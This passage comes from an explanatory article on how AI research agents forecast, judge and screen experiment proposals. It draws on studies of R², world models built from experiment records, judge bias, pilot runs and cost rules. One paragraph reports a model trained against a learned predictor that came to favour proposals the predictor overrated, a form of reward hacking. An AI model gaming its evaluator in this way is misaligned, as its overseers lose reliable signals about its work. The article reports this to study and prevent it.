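An agent should scale these forecasts down, even though they fall short on the largest changes. Any forecaster with incomplete information will fall short there, because part of what made those changes large was unpredictable. The slope in the table is for predicting the forecast from the outcome, but an agent needs to predict the outcome from the forecast. The slope for that is R² divided by the slope in the table, which for Opus 5.5 is 0.49/0.61, or 0.80. A forecast gain of 2σ therefore went with an actual gain of roughly 1.6σ. By the same calculation,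 the forecasts of all five models were too large.

Accuracy varied greatly by task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on leaf classification. The two image tasks were the hardest for the best model. On dog breeds, for example, GPT-6 Astra suggested training the first classifier with a penalty on large weights ten times stronger, expecting this to lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29σ, but it rose by 1.00σ.

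More reasoning raised R² for the three strongest models (from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5) but made little difference for the other two. Removing the code from the prompt lowered R² for the same three. The headline figure therefore applies to screening proposals after their code has been written, and forecasts from a written proposal alone would probably be worse.

The mix of ideas may also make the models' forecasts look better than they would in practice. Half of the ideas were intended to make results worse, which widens the range of outcomes and makes a high R² easier to reach, whereas every proposal in a real queue is meant to help. On the other hand, Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the unexplained variation is training noise that no forecaster could predict. All the tasks were small, with runs of at most 15 minutes.

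### Why the top-ranked idea captures √R² of the best gain

Bansal and colleagues use R² as their main measure because, under a simple model, it determines how good the chosen idea will be. Let $G$ be an idea's actual gain and $P$ the forecast, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose that together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve with a positive correlation $\rho$. The gain then splits into a part that the forecast captures and a part that it misses:

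$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero whatever the forecast was. Now suppose the agent picks the idea with the highest forecast out of $n$. That forecast has an expected value of $m_n$, the expected maximum of $n$ draws introduced earlier. The noise averages out, so the expected gain of the chosen idea is

$$E[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\, m_n$$

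An agent that knew every outcome would pick the idea with the highest $G$. The gains also follow a standard bell curve, so the expected gain of the best idea is $m_n$. Dividing one by the other leaves $\rho$. For a straight-line fit, $R^2 = \rho^2$, so

$$\frac{E[G_{\text{chosen}}]}{E[G_{\text{best}}]} = \rho = \sqrt{R^2}$$

With an R² of 0.49, the share is 0.7. Among 16 ideas, $m_n$ is about 1.77, so the best idea should be about 1.77 standard deviations above the average and the chosen one about 1.24. For Kimi K3, with an R² of 0.13, the share is 0.36, so the chosen idea should be only about 0.64 standard deviations above the average.

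In this model, the chance that forecasts put a random pair of ideas in the right order is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is about 75% when $\rho$ is 0.7. Ordering three pairs in four correctly is therefore enough to capture most of the available gain, if the bell curve is a fair description.

The 70% share is measured from the average idea, not from the existing method. If the average idea scores one standard deviation below the existing method, the best of 16 ideas improves on that method by 0.77 standard deviations and the chosen idea by only 0.24, less than a third as much. An agent also chooses among ideas for a single task, so the relevant R² is the one for that task. For Opus 5.5, the share would be 97% on toxic comments and 62% on dog breeds, while for GPT-6 Astra on leaf classification it would be 14%.

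The bell curve is itself doubtful here, since most ideas in the experiment barely changed the score and a few changed it a lot. When one idea in fifty accounts for nearly all the progress, the model needs to recognise that idea, and an average over all fifty barely measures whether it can.

### Do records of earlier experiments help?

The forecasters in that experiment had no results from similar experiments to learn from. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) supplied such results in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They made Claude Opus 5 a *research world model*, which predicts the result of a proposed change in a given research setting, by adding records of past experiments to its prompt. Each record describes a setting, a change and the measured gain. They collected 2,653 records from nine settings, and the experiments took about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 processors.

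The predictions were scored by rank correlation, which measures how closely the predicted order matches the actual one. Across five settings, records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77.

A model can rank ideas well overall and still miss the best ones, so it was also tested on selecting 3 ideas from random groups of 16. The last three columns below show the gain lost in this selection, which is the difference in gain between the best of the 16 ideas and the best of the 3 selected.

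| Setting | Rank correlation without records | With records | Gain lost: random choice | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (bits per byte) | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.0132 | 0.0028 | 0.0007 |
| Training a diffusion language model (bits per byte) | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.0109 | 0.0031 | 0.0005 |
| Teaching mathematics (percentage points) | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
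| Teaching coding (percentage points) | 0.48 | 0.62 | 4.16 | 2.20 | 0.83 |
| Speeding up a model (tokens per second) | 0.54 | 0.88 | 4.31 | 3.60 | 2.53 |

(Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.)

On average, the records cut the lost gain by 58.2%. A second measure, based on both choosing several good ideas and ranking them correctly, rose from 0.599 to 0.785 out of 1.

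Some of these savings are small in absolute terms. In the first setting, using the records saved 0.0021 bits per byte, less than the standard deviation of 0.0054 from retraining the unchanged model with different random seeds. The model without records had already avoided most of the loss from choosing at random. In the last setting, a simple method that copies the results of the most similar past changes lost 1.62 tokens per second, less than the language model with records, even though its overall ranking was worse.

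Records from other settings helped less. When the model had 244 records from four related settings and none from the target, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, and the lost gain fell by 52.2%. On Marin, one of the five targets, the model's choices were slightly worse with the records than without them.

Results from other settings can lead to wrong predictions. Muon is an optimiser, a procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training. The similarity method predicted that a Muon variant would improve a model called Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte, because most records of similar changes in other settings showed gains. But Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without any records, had predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035, presumably because it took the existing recipe into account.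 Across the Nanochat tests, the similarity method lost more gain than random selection did.

*MLE-World* (2026), which trains a model to predict the output of machine-learning programs, found that looking up a similar program rarely gave the right cause of failure, because changing one line can produce a different error. A record of a past experiment is therefore most useful when it includes the exact starting code as well as the change.

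Records seem to matter more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in the first setting. Their rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so even the weakest model with records beat the strongest without. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased its correlation by only 0.04. These results come from one setting with 320 closely related records, and few agents will have that much experience of a new problem.

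A predictor can also become less accurate when an agent is trained to get high ratings from it. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes that a predictor, called a research world model, rated highly. Such training can require more than 25,000 evaluations, which could take over a million processor-hours if all of them were run. Using predicted ratings saves computing time, but it also rewards proposals that the predictor overrates. When the predictor's records stayed fixed, its ranking of new proposals eventually became worse than random. Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by regularly running some of the top-rated proposals and adding the real results to the records.

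### What if there is no score to predict?

Researchers make many decisions before anyone has a benchmark. For example, a team that has finished one project has to decide what to study next, and no single number can measure whether it chose well. Researchers often call the judgment behind these decisions *research taste*.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested LLMs' research taste with 80 pairs of research directions based on 19 machine-learning papers. One direction in each pair was the paper's own suggestion for future work, and the other came from a similar paper. For example, one paper was about agents that search biomedical papers. Its authors wanted to give the agents tools that scientists use, such as following citations. The alternative was to let experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

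Eight models compared the authors' direction with an alternative, seeing each pair in both orders. Depending on the model, they chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs and the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. In the remaining 12.5% to 28.7%, their choice changed with the order. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

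A choice that agrees with the authors may still be wrong, because nobody pursued both directions and compared the results. Authors may suggest a direction because it suits their equipment or follows easily from what they have built. Other researchers seriously suggested the alternative, and it might have been better.

A model could score well without any judgment. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' direction was closer in meaning to the description of their project. Always picking the closer option would therefore agree with the authors 80% of the time, more than any of the eight models did.

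Predicting what a paper's authors would choose to do next is also different from judging what the project should do next. One paper described a team of scientific agents whose simulation agent received the right tasks only 75% of the time. When asked for the best next step, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to make the agents more reliable on long tasks. When asked to predict the authors' choice, it switched to their actual suggestion, which was to improve the software that coordinates the agents. An agent that screens proposals needs to judge what the project should do next, and a high score on predicting the authors' choices would not show that it can.

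A model's disagreement with researchers isn't evidence that it has better taste, either. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong and colleagues had experts review AI proposals, and the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper received the worst reviews. This suggests that most of them were weak rather than overlooked opportunities. But the experts were also predicting which proposals would succeed, and nobody ran the proposals to check.

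### How reliable are model judges?

A judge model often changes its answer when only the presentation changes. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) describes a test in which four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent, which left that judge with a usable verdict on at most 47% of pairs.

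Trehan and Chopra found the same problem, to a lesser degree, with research directions, which are closer to research proposals than summaries are. The bias also depends on the model, so developers need to test the judge they plan to use. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini favoured it on 17, which could easily be chance. Training can help. Mule and colleagues report that their trained models gave consistent answers on more than 85% of pairs.

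Tournaments do not remove such errors. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no ranking fits all three verdicts. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* notes that language models do produce circular judgments like this, and that Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches. Two proposals with nearly equal ratings might swap places if the same matches came in a different order.

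*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. It is hard to measure, since a strong model may rate its own answers higher because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier work that found judges favouring models from their own family, and stresses the need to adjust for quality.

Bansal and colleagues made this adjustment by comparing each model's forecast for its own idea with the other four models' forecasts for the same idea. The models were only 0.01σ more optimistic about their own ideas (95% interval −0.06σ to +0.08σ). This is good evidence against a large bias in numerical forecasts, but it may not apply to ratings of appeal, which can't be checked against a result. Hiding who wrote each proposal is still a sensible precaution, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels naming the author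 can bias a judge for or against a text.

### Is it better to rank proposals or refine them?

An agent can also improve proposals before choosing among them. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (Zhang, 2026) studied how to divide a limited budget for this. A small Qwen model wrote 16 raw ideas on each of ten topics. The system then returned raw ideas, ranked them, or rewrote some to specify a method, data, baseline and metric. The same model scored the final 50 ideas, and Zhang counted those that scored at least 6 and did not duplicate another.

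| Strategy | Strong, distinct ideas out of 50 | Average score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first raw ideas | 0 | 3.9 | 61,000 |
| Rank the raw ideas | 0 | 2.7 | 77,000 |
| Refine all 50 | 21.8 | 6.4 | 115,000 |
| Refine 4 random ideas per topic | 22.2 | 6.0 | 105,000 |
| Refine 4 varied ideas per topic | 23.7 | 6.2 | 105,000 |

The "varied" strategy picks ideas one at a time. Each remaining idea $c$ gets the score

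$$0.65\,q(c) - 0.35\,\max_{c' \in S} \text{sim}(c, c')$$

where $q(c)$ is higher for ideas nearer the top of the list, $S$ contains the ideas already chosen, and sim measures how similar two ideas are. A promising idea can lose its place if the system has already chosen something close to it.

Ranking used more tokens than taking the first ideas, and the ideas it chose scored lower. Choosing four ideas at random worked almost as well as choosing varied ones. So most of the improvement came from rewriting the ideas, and little came from choosing which ones to rewrite.

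The scoring guide rewarded the details that refinement adds, so higher scores after refinement were nearly inevitable. Four outside judge models also preferred the refined ideas, giving them an average of 6.87 out of 9 compared with 5.31 for the others, but they disagreed about which refinement strategy was best. The results show how to get more complete proposals for less money, but nobody carried out any of the ideas, so it is still unknown whether those proposals would work.

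### What should a screen do when it cannot tell?

A screen first has to recognise that it cannot tell. For pairs, the agent can ask in both orders, allow "equal" as an answer, and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. For forecasts, it can compare the predicted gap between two ideas with the usual error. In the bell-curve model with an R² of 0.49, the noise in the difference between two ideas has a standard deviation of

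$$\sqrt{2(1-0.49)} \approx 1.01$$

in units of σ. If one idea's forecast is 0.25σ higher, after scaling the forecasts down as described above, it will really be better only about 60% of the time. With a gap of 1σ, the figure is about 84%. A ranked list shows both gaps in the same way, as first place and second place, so a screen should also report the size of the gap.

A tie is no reason to reject either proposal. The agent can pick the one that differs more from those it has already run, or choose at random. Random choices also help test the judge, because they produce results for proposals it would not have picked.

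When the choice matters, a small experiment is usually more informative than another model's prediction. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the better of two machine-learning programs, leaving out near-ties. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each right 65% to 67% of the time, and combining their reasoning gave 69%. When GPT-5 could first run pilot experiments for five minutes, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. Four hours of experiments used 48 times as much computing and raised accuracy only to 84.0%.

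The gains carried over to complete research runs. Foster and colleagues had an agent write 15 candidate programs at each step and run only the one a model preferred. Over 20 tasks, the agent's average score was 0.684 with random choice, 0.711 with the model's choice, and 0.729 when five-minute pilots informed the choice. Running every candidate and keeping the best would have given 0.748, not counting the extra computing.

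A pilot predicts poorly if it removes what makes a proposal work. The five-minute pilots saved time by using less data or shorter training. Those that used all the data predicted better, while those that dropped the learning-rate schedule or simplified the image augmentation predicted much worse. The full programs often depended on these features.

The agent can also start the full experiment and decide early whether to continue. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On smooth curves, the best model's error was about two-thirds lower than the error from assuming the score would stay where it was. On the noisier curves from reinforcement learning, it was 43% lower. Showing the model related runs cut its error on the smooth curves by 39%.

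Early results can be misleading when a change takes effect late. In one set of runs, the change began only after the first 20% of the run, and choosing the run with the better early results picked the better run in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and ordered all 36 pairs correctly. But no method could reliably identify the runs that would fail, so a good start is not enough reason to stop monitoring a run.

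## When is screening proposals better than running more experiments?

Forecasts and pilots save runs, but they also use resources, and any screen will reject some good proposals. Whether screening is worthwhile depends mainly on the resources a run takes and how well the screen separates good proposals from bad ones.

### A thousand proposals, twenty of them true

In a hypothetical case, an agent has 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are true. Its experiments detect a true effect 80% of the time (80% *power*) and have a false-positive rate of 5%. If the agent tests every proposal, it gets 16 true findings and 49 false ones on average, so only about 25% of its positive results are true.

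If the agent adds a screen that passes 80% of the true proposals and 20% of the false ones, it runs 16 true proposals and 196 false ones, or 212 in all. These produce 12.8 true findings and 9.8 false ones, so 57% of the positive results are true.

The screen rejects four of the 20 true proposals, and the experiments miss 3.2 of the other 16. The agent therefore misses 7.2 true proposals, compared with 4 when it tests every proposal, but it saves 788 runs.

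This kind of arithmetic became well known through Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, who argued that findings are less reliable in fields that test many relationships with little preselection. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, showed that repeating studies also raises the share of findings that are true. In the example, the agent could repeat every experiment that gives a positive result and keep only the findings that hold up twice:

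| Strategy | Runs | True findings | False findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 1,000 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Screen, then run | 212 | 12.8 | 9.8 | 57% |
| Run everything, repeat the positives | 1,065 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 84% |
| Screen, run, repeat the positives | 235 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 95% |

Repeating experiments that gave positive results removes more false findings than screening proposals does, and loses the same number of true ones. If false findings are the only concern and runs take few resources, the agent should repeat experiments instead of screening. However, screening needs only a fifth as many runs.

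Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, write the same calculation for drug discovery as a product of odds. Each stage multiplies the odds that a surviving candidate is good by the ratio of its two pass rates:

$$\frac{20}{980} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.8}{0.2}}_{\text{screen}} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.8}{0.05}}_{\text{experiment}} \approx 1.31$$

Odds of 1.31 to 1 correspond to the 57% in the table. The two ratios are likelihood ratios, like the ones that measure how much we can learn from a single result.

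Multiplying them assumes that the screen and the experiment make independent errors. False proposals that pass the screen must be no more likely than other false proposals to give a false positive, and true ones that pass must be no easier to detect than other true ones. The assumption fails if a flaw in a dataset makes some false proposals look promising and also makes their experiments succeed, because the screen then selects proposals that give false positives. In the worst case, all 49 of the proposals that would give false positives pass the screen, and only 21% of the findings are true, a lower share than with no screen.

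The example also treats every proposal as either true or false, as does Ioannidis's model. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics have found that model's assumptions pessimistic. Most proposals from machine-learning agents raise or lower a score by varying amounts, so "true" has to mean that the gain is large enough to matter. With a lower threshold, more than 20 of the 1,000 proposals would count as true.

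### How much should a screen cost?

The four rejected ideas matter less when the agent can write more proposals. With a budget of 1,000 runs, it could screen about 4,700 proposals, run the 1,000 or so that pass, and find about 60 true ideas instead of 16. This leaves open how much it should spend on screening.

Let $c$ be the cost of a run, $s$ the cost of screening one proposal and $p$ the share of proposals that are good. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of good and bad proposals that pass the screen, and assume that a run always shows correctly whether a proposal is good. Without a screen, the agent needs an average of $1/p$ runs per success, so the average cost per success is $c/p$.

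With a screen, the agent pays $s$ for every proposal and $c$ for every proposal that passes. A share $pa$ of all proposals end in success, so each success costs

$$\frac{s + c\,[\,pa + (1-p)b\,]}{pa}$$

Screening is cheaper when this is less than $c/p$. Multiplying both sides by $pa$ gives

$$s + c\,pa + c(1-p)b < ca$$

and moving the terms in $c$ to the right gives the rule

$$s < c\,(1-p)(a-b)$$

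In the example, the limit is $c \times 0.98 \times 0.6$, so screening a proposal can cost up to 59% as much as running it and still save money. If the screen passed 30% of the good proposals and 20% of the bad ones, the limit would fall to about 10%. A screen that passes both kinds at the same rate cannot save money even if it is free.

When good proposals are rare, their exact share, $p$, has little effect on the limit. Raising it from 2% to 10% lowers the limit from 59% to 54% of the cost of a run. An agent can therefore apply the rule without a precise estimate of $p$, but it needs to know whether its screen works.

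The rule still holds if the experiment misses some true effects, because that raises the cost per success by the same factor with or without the screen. False positives from the experiment favour screening when each one leads to expensive follow-up work. The cost of writing proposals makes screening less worthwhile, because the agent has to replace the good proposals that the screen rejects. If each proposal costs $g$ to write, the limit falls by $g(1-a)$.

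When the agent has a fixed list of proposals, it can't replace a rejected idea, so the rule no longer applies. The screen in the example saves 788 runs and rejects four true ideas, or one for every 197 runs saved. If the screen uses no resources and the test is reliable, the agent should screen only if a true idea is worth less than 197 runs, and a treatment for a fatal disease might well be worth more.

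### Peirce's economy of research

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked on this problem in his 1879 "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research." *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) describes the note as presenting an economic model of how to select research projects.

In a 1901 manuscript, *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, Peirce observed that disproving a single hypothesis might take several able people their whole working lives, and that the number of possible hypotheses could be enormous. He concluded that inquiry would often be hopeless unless people could guess right more often than chance. The difference $a-b$ in the cost rule measures this ability.

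In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce said that proposals for hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood". He advised testing a hypothesis that takes two or three days to test before one that takes a month, even if the quicker one seems much less likely.

A short calculation shows how much less likely it can be. Suppose that a researcher will stop after the first success, and that two hypotheses have chances of success $p_1$ and $p_2$ and testing costs $c_1$ and $c_2$. Starting with the first has an expected cost of $c_1 + (1-p_1)c_2$, and starting with the second costs $c_2 + (1-p_2)c_1$. The first order is cheaper when

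$$\frac{p_1}{c_1} > \frac{p_2}{c_2}$$

A three-day test should come before a 30-day test unless the hypothesis behind the longer test is more than ten times as likely to be true. If the hypothesis behind the three-day test has a 10% chance of being true and the other has a 50% chance, starting with the three-day test takes 30 days on average, and starting with the 30-day test takes 31.5.

Peirce also warned against giving much weight to how likely a hypothesis seems before testing, because such judgments are mostly subjective. He made an exception for extreme cases, such as a man who claims to turn lead into gold. The warning fits the Stanford execution trial, in which experts' ratings of proposals barely predicted the results. It applies less well when a model can forecast from records of hundreds of similar experiments.

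An experiment's computing needs are usually easier to estimate than its chance of success, so some agents screen ideas by the computing they require. *AutoSci* (2026) describes a research agent that looked for ways to speed up programs on graphics processors, with a budget of four A40 processors. It dropped two ideas because even their pilots needed too much computing time, postponed a third because the preparation would have used up the main budget, and selected another for the full experiment. This kind of screening keeps a project within budget, but it does not make the surviving idea more likely to work.

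### The robot scientist's choice of experiments

Choosing the cheapest experiment each time can be wasteful, as an early test of an automated laboratory showed. King, Whelan and colleagues (2004), in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, built a system that worked out what certain yeast genes do. (Later accounts often call it Adam, but Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, date Adam's commissioning to the end of 2005, so the 2004 robot was a forerunner.)

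Each hypothesis matched a gene to an enzyme in the pathway that makes three amino acids. To test it, the robot took yeast that lacked the gene, added one or two nutrients and measured growth. If a missing enzyme blocks the pathway at one step, adding a nutrient that the pathway makes after that step should restore growth.

Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists nine available nutrients, with relative costs from 10 to 9,375. Pairing eight genes with 45 nutrient combinations gave 360 possible experiments, which would have taken the robot more than 180 days. The researchers allowed five rounds, or about ten days.

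Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, explain how the system chose. It looked for the experiment that minimised the expected cost of getting down to one hypothesis. Let $M$ be the set of remaining hypotheses and $C_e$ the cost of experiment $e$. A positive result leaves the subset $M_e^{+}$ and a negative result leaves $M_e^{-}$. If $P(e)$ is the probability of a positive result, the expected cost is

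$$EC(M) = \min_e \left[\, C_e + P(e)\,EC(M_e^{+}) + (1-P(e))\,EC(M_e^{-}) \,\right]$$

The cost is zero once at most one hypothesis remains. Calculating it exactly would require working through every possible sequence of experiments, so the system estimated how many more experiments it would need and multiplied that number by their average cost.

This strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. It also did about as well as graduate students in computer science and biology. The formula takes into account that testing a cheap nutrient can't rule out any of the remaining hypotheses if they all predict the same growth.

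The threefold saving is better evidence for the strategy than the hundredfold one. The most expensive nutrient appears in 9 of the 45 combinations, so a random choice would include it about one time in five. Avoiding that nutrient would save a great deal of money without any reasoning about hypotheses.

The robot also had an advantage over most language-model agents. It worked from a short list of explicit hypotheses and a logical model that predicted the result of each experiment. But even a detailed model can leave out something important. Sparkes and colleagues report that Adam later confirmed 12 of its 20 hypotheses about yeast genes but reached a wrong conclusion about another because its model did not cover one way that cells regulate enzymes.

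### What more runs can add

The main argument for running more experiments is that their results can help the agent write better proposals later. The cost rule leaves this out because it treats a run only as a way to sort good proposals from bad ones.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* tested this with a search guided by results. On a task of training a small language model to solve mathematics problems, the search worked as follows:

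1. The model proposes 50 ideas, and an automated system writes the code and runs them.
2. In the next round, the model writes about half of its ideas by combining earlier ones that beat the baseline.
3. For the other half, it sees a random sample of earlier ideas and has to propose something completely different.
4. The share of new directions shrinks over later rounds, up to ten in total.

The best accuracy rose from a baseline of 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student solution in a Stanford course with the same task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the winning method, which removed two standard features of the training algorithm and then tuned its settings. A reviewer looking for originality might well have rejected it.

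On a second task, training a small language model quickly, the search cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the best human solution took 2.1. The researchers also compared the search with unguided sampling on this task by having GPT-5 write up to 240 ideas, either in rounds of 80 guided by earlier results or without seeing any results. The guided search did clearly better from the first round that could use earlier results.

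The 69.4% is the best validation score among hundreds of attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat, though luck is unlikely to account for most of the 21-point gain. The researchers did not test whether the winning ideas work on larger models or other data, or compare the search with an agent that screens its ideas before running them. The study therefore shows that an agent should use the results of experiments it has run, but not that it should run every idea.

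Peirce's *Economy of Research* gives a rule for when to stop such a search, which is to put effort into the most rewarding study until it yields no more than starting another would, then divide the effort between the two. Of the three models that ran the search, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas in later rounds. The ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 stopped improving early, and the computing time after that would probably have been better used on another direction.

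### Why a better average may not help

The same study also used results to train a model, Qwen3-30B, to write better ideas. It used *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model to produce more of the kinds of output that are rewarded. In each round, the model wrote 256 ideas for the mathematics task. The reward for each idea was the accuracy it achieved, or zero if the run failed.

Average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, but the best result in each round did not improve. The model had learned to avoid failed runs. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, so its reasoning became shorter. On the other task, as described earlier, it settled on two simple changes.

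For most purposes, one large improvement is worth more than a hundred harmless ideas. If developers judge a screen by the share of approved proposals that succeed, it can end up favoring harmless ideas, because the easiest way to raise that share is to approve only safe proposals. The size of the best gain per unit of computing is a better measure.

### DeepScientist's 5,000 ideas

In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combined screening with a very large number of experiments. The system worked on finding which agent caused a failure in a group of agents, making language models run faster and detecting AI-written text. It proposed about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100, of which 21 improved on the existing methods.

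A language model gave each idea scores from 0 to 100 for usefulness ($v_u$), quality ($v_q$) and the value of exploring it ($v_e$). The system then ran the idea with the highest value of

$$w_u v_u + w_q v_q + \kappa v_e$$

where $w_u$ and $w_q$ are weights and a larger $\kappa$ favours unfamiliar directions. Results went into a shared memory, which the system used when it wrote and scored later ideas.

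About 1.9% of the ideas that the system selected for testing succeeded. Weng and colleagues also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of the three problems and report a success rate of effectively zero. At the selected ideas' success rate, the 300 random ideas should have produced about six successes, so selection seems to have helped. Weng and colleagues estimate that testing every idea would have taken more than 100,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 20,000 for the selected ideas.

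The random test is too small to show how many good ideas the screen rejected. If the 21 successes were the only good ideas among the 5,000, a random sample of 300 would probably contain one or two, but could easily contain none. Distinguishing a screen that misses almost nothing from one that misses half of the good ideas would take several times as many random runs.

Many of the failures had more to do with coding errors than with the choice of ideas. Experts examined 300 failed trials and found that about 60% had ended early because of errors in the code. If that share holds for all the failures, only about 450 of the 1,100 ideas were properly tested. If the rest had also run properly and succeeded at the same rate, about 50 ideas would have succeeded instead of 21. The real figure would probably be lower, since ideas that are hard to implement may also be worse. Still, better coding might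 have helped as much as a better screen.

More computing power also helped. In week-long tests, the system found one improvement with 4 processors and eleven with 16. Weng and colleagues call the relationship nearly linear, but that is a strong conclusion from so few points. They suggest parallel searches did well partly because they shared findings.

### How costs differ between fields

Multiplying the cost of a run by 0.59, the figure from the worked example, gives a rough idea of how much screening is justified for different kinds of test:

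| Kind of test | Cost of one run | Most that screening a proposal should cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check of a short program (invented) | 1 second | 0.6 seconds |
| One DeepScientist trial | About 18 GPU-hours | About 11 GPU-hours |
| One project in the Stanford execution trial | 103 hours of a researcher's time | About 61 hours |

In the first row, asking a language model for an opinion would take longer than running the program. Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, note that checking a candidate takes almost no resources in mathematics and in searches for better programs. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have therefore improved bounds on decades-old open problems. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

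In the last row, a panel could spend a working week on each proposal and still save money, but only if it separated good proposals from bad ones as well as the hypothetical screen does. Expert reviewers in the trial showed no sign of being able to do this.

Weng and colleagues similarly recommend large-scale trial and error for tasks with quick feedback, but consider it impractical for training large foundation models or making new drugs. Even moderate costs can be too high for a small group. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that needed about ten ideas per starting paper to get one success, and notes that many university laboratories cannot afford to test ideas on a large scale.

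The cost of the particular test matters more than the field. In computer science, one training run for a large model can cost more than thousands of biological tests. Eve, the robot the Chalmers laboratory later used for yeast, can test more than 10,000 compounds a day.

Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, describe how Eve combined both approaches. It first tested a random part of its compound library without screening. From the confirmed hits, it learned to predict a compound's activity from its structure. It then chose further compounds in batches of 64, favouring those with high predicted activity and those whose activity was most uncertain. The researchers used an economic model to weigh the tests Eve skipped against the hits it missed, and found the selective approach cheaper than testing the whole library.

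A screening test helps only if it predicts the outcome that matters. Scannell and Bosley point out that drug companies became much more efficient at making and testing compounds, yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. In their model, raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the result in patients by 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

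The bell-curve model of selection gives a similar answer. Choosing the best of 1,000 proposals with a correlation of 0.4 has the same expected gain as choosing the best of about 130 with a correlation of 0.5. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that laboratory models of disease have become less predictive over time, partly because the best ones led to good treatments and researchers moved on to other diseases. Their calculation does show that a large increase in testing can fail to improve results.

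### Do screens discard unusual ideas?

A screen that learns from past successes may reject a proposal just because nothing like it has worked before. Human reviewers have a similar problem. Scientists have judged hypotheses more feasible when those hypotheses resembled their own work.

One remedy is to reserve some runs for proposals that the screen ranked low, but choosing them at random works poorly when good ideas are rare and the screen is decent. In the worked example, the 788 rejected proposals include four true ones, of which experiments would detect 3.2 on average. If the agent moves 21 of its 212 runs to randomly chosen rejects, it loses about 1.3 true findings and gains about 0.09.

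The reserved runs are more useful for checking the screen. If results are scores rather than just successes and failures, every run helps. With 20 accepted and 20 rejected proposals, the standard error of the difference between their average results is $\sqrt{2/20}$, or about 0.32 standard deviations. If accepted proposals did a full standard deviation better, the difference would stand out. If no difference is visible, the agent has a reason to stop screening.

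To keep this check fair, the agent should choose the rejects at random and record each one's chance of being chosen. If it runs only the rejects it finds interesting, it has applied a second screen, and the results won't represent the rejects as a whole.

An agent searching for unusual discoveries should reserve runs for them, separate from the runs that check the screen, and choose the two sets differently. DeepScientist's $\kappa$ and Eve's preference for uncertain compounds both favor cases where the prediction could easily be wrong. Running a proposal that the agent cannot judge is usually more productive than running one it confidently expects to fail. The best size for either reserve depends on the budget, and no study of research agents appears to have measured it. A new screen should get more checking runs than one that has already predicted hundreds of results.

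### Is planning really a separate stage?

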